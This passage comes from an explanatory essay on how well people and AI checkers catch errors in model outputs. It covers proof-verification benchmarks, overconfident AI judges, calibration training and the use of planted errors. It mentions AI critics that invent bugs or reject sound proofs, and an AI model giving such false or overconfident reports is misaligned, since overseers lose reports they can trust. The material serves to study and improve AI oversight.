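Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 problems wrong, and on fraction problems it gets 20 wrong and 40 right. The fraction group's coverage is 20% and its error ratio is 0.5. A user who stops trusting the model on fractions avoids 20 errors but gives up 40 correct answers, and the other 80 errors remain.

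The researchers set the minimum error ratio at 0.5 and found five such groups in GPT-3.5's answers to a set of school mathematics problems. Together, the groups covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o had one group, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Both models are old, but the comparison suggests simple warnings may cover fewer errors as models improve. Automatic methods for finding the patterns also gave mixed results.

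In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching people these patterns helped them predict when the model would fail, but did not improve the combined accuracy of people and the model. Someone can know that an answer is doubtful without being able to work out the right one. The prediction is still useful to a rater, who can send a doubtful solution to an expert. But these patterns describe kinds of problems that a model gets wrong, so they don't help a rater find the faulty step in a particular solution.

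Another possibility is to draw attention to inconsistencies, meaning statements that cannot all be true. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with the help of prepared AI answers. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong, and feel more confident in their own answers. People relied less on wrong AI answers when the explanation was inconsistent or when the answer came with links to sources. Sources also made people rely more on right answers.

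The evidence on inconsistencies is weaker because they occurred naturally in only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers. Those three may have been less convincing for other reasons, and the other nine had no inconsistencies to alert readers. Kim and colleagues recommend highlighting inconsistencies but did not test this. Highlighting could help readers like Glenberg's participants, who missed contradictions even when searching for them. It would not help with omissions or with arguments that are wrong but consistent.

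### Models that reject or accept almost everything

In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested how well 24 models could check proofs in formal logic, where a program can determine whether each step is valid. One set contained 247 sound proofs and 53 that the researchers had corrupted, for instance by negating the conclusion of a step. The table compares four of the models with an imaginary checker that accepts every proof.

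| Checker | Correct verdicts on all 300 proofs | Flawed proofs rejected with the error located |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 64% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18% | at most 2% |
| Grok 3 | 18% | at most 2% |
| Accepts every proof | 82% | 0% |

DeepSeek V3 and Grok 3 rejected every proof, including all 247 sound ones. Their verdicts were therefore right on every flawed proof, but their sensitivity was zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the right verdict on 98% of the proofs and did almost as well on the flawed ones alone. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the results for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 show that a model can do well overall and still fail to locate the error in at least a quarter of flawed proofs.

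Other models were too lenient. On a different set of 300 proofs, half of them sound, Llama 3.1 405B accepted 84%, so it must have accepted at least about two thirds of the flawed ones. A single verdict from a model with such an extreme bias is almost useless, however confident it sounds.

Some false objections contained signs of doubt. GPT-4.1 rejected one sound proof and then, while explaining the supposed error, concluded that the proof was correct. Detailed objections could also be false, as with critics that invent bugs. DeepSeek V3's error descriptions averaged 424 characters when it wrongly rejected a proof and 281 when it correctly identified an error. The difference in length was statistically significant for some models, so Arkoudas and Batzoglou suggest using length as an easily measured sign of uncertainty.

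The researchers also found that models often recognize their own errors when they see them out of context. In one proof, GPT-5.2 concluded that statement B was true because either A or B was true. When asked about that inference alone, it rejected the step and gave a counterexample. The researchers repeated this test with nine leading models, using one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error (58 to 161 steps per model). The models rejected every step and rated most of the errors as trivial.

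A model that rejected everything would also have scored 100% on these faulty steps, but the counterexamples show that the models identified why the steps failed. This suggests that a developer can check a model's work by giving it each step of its own solution separately, without the surrounding argument. This would work best where each step includes the facts it relies on, as in these proofs. A missing case or a proof of the wrong claim may not show up in any single step.

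### Training models to report their doubts

The proof-checking tests recorded verdicts but not confidence. In a related task, models had to fill gaps in proofs and state how confident they were. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that many of the models were badly calibrated and mostly overconfident. Accepting every answer above some confidence level would therefore be unreliable.

Developers can also measure an AI judge's confidence by looking at the probability it assigns to each possible verdict, rather than asking how confident it is. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* describes judges used this way as badly overconfident and notes that the order of the options can affect their verdicts. The paper proposes training other models with calibrated scores instead, which would reflect uncertainty and mean the same thing from one question to the next. The scores would have to stay calibrated as the trained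 model changes.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers makes models too confident in their wrong answers. They show that the changes to a model that most improve accuracy conflict with those that reduce calibration error. Separating the two goals in training kept accuracy about as high as with a standard method and greatly reduced overconfidence. They tested models that solve problems, but verifiers may develop the same fault because developers often train them in a similar way, by rewarding correct verdicts.

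A checker rewarded only for correct verdicts has no incentive to report doubt. One standard remedy is a penalty equal to the square of the difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose a checker is right 70% of the time. If it always states 95%, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95², or about 0.27. If it always states 70%, the average falls to 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21, the lowest that any fixed confidence can achieve at that accuracy.

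### Whether planted errors improve calibration

Planted errors would be convenient for this kind of training because the trainer knows which verdicts are right. But the experiments described so far do not show that practising on planted errors improves calibration in people or models.

For people, the closest evidence comes from the decimal tutor, where pupils who had studied erroneous examples were better at judging whether their own test answers were right. This may partly reflect better decimal skills. The BMJ's trial suggests that training can also make people expect more improvement than they get.

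Research on AI checkers has mostly not measured overconfidence. Chi and Wang's main test, for example, depended only on how their verifiers ranked solutions. The ranking would be the same if every score were too high by the same amount, so the test did not measure calibration. The Self-Play Critic's results show how often it accepted sound steps and flagged wrong ones, but not how confident it was.

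Practice could even make calibration worse if flawed solutions are much more common in training than at work. The invented rater introduced at the start, who catches 50% of flawed solutions and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones, shows how large this effect can be.

| | Practice: half of solutions flawed | Work: 2% of solutions flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flags that are right | 83% | 9% |
| Approvals that are right | 64% | 99% |

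A rater who learned from practice to be 83% confident in each flag would be far too confident in flags at work and too doubtful about approvals. Trainers could reduce this problem by telling raters how common errors are in each setting and showing them how that changes the chance that a flag is correct.

A checker can also become overconfident if planted errors are easier to catch than natural ones. The Qwen model that practised multiplication recognized nearly every planted error but missed 22% of the natural ones, so anyone who judged it by the planted errors would have overestimated how many natural errors it catches.

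Planted errors could still help raters learn how much they miss. A supervisor could mix some into a rater's ordinary work, ask the rater to estimate how many they caught, and reveal the true number. If the planted errors were easier to spot than natural ones, the rater should expect to miss a larger share of the natural errors.
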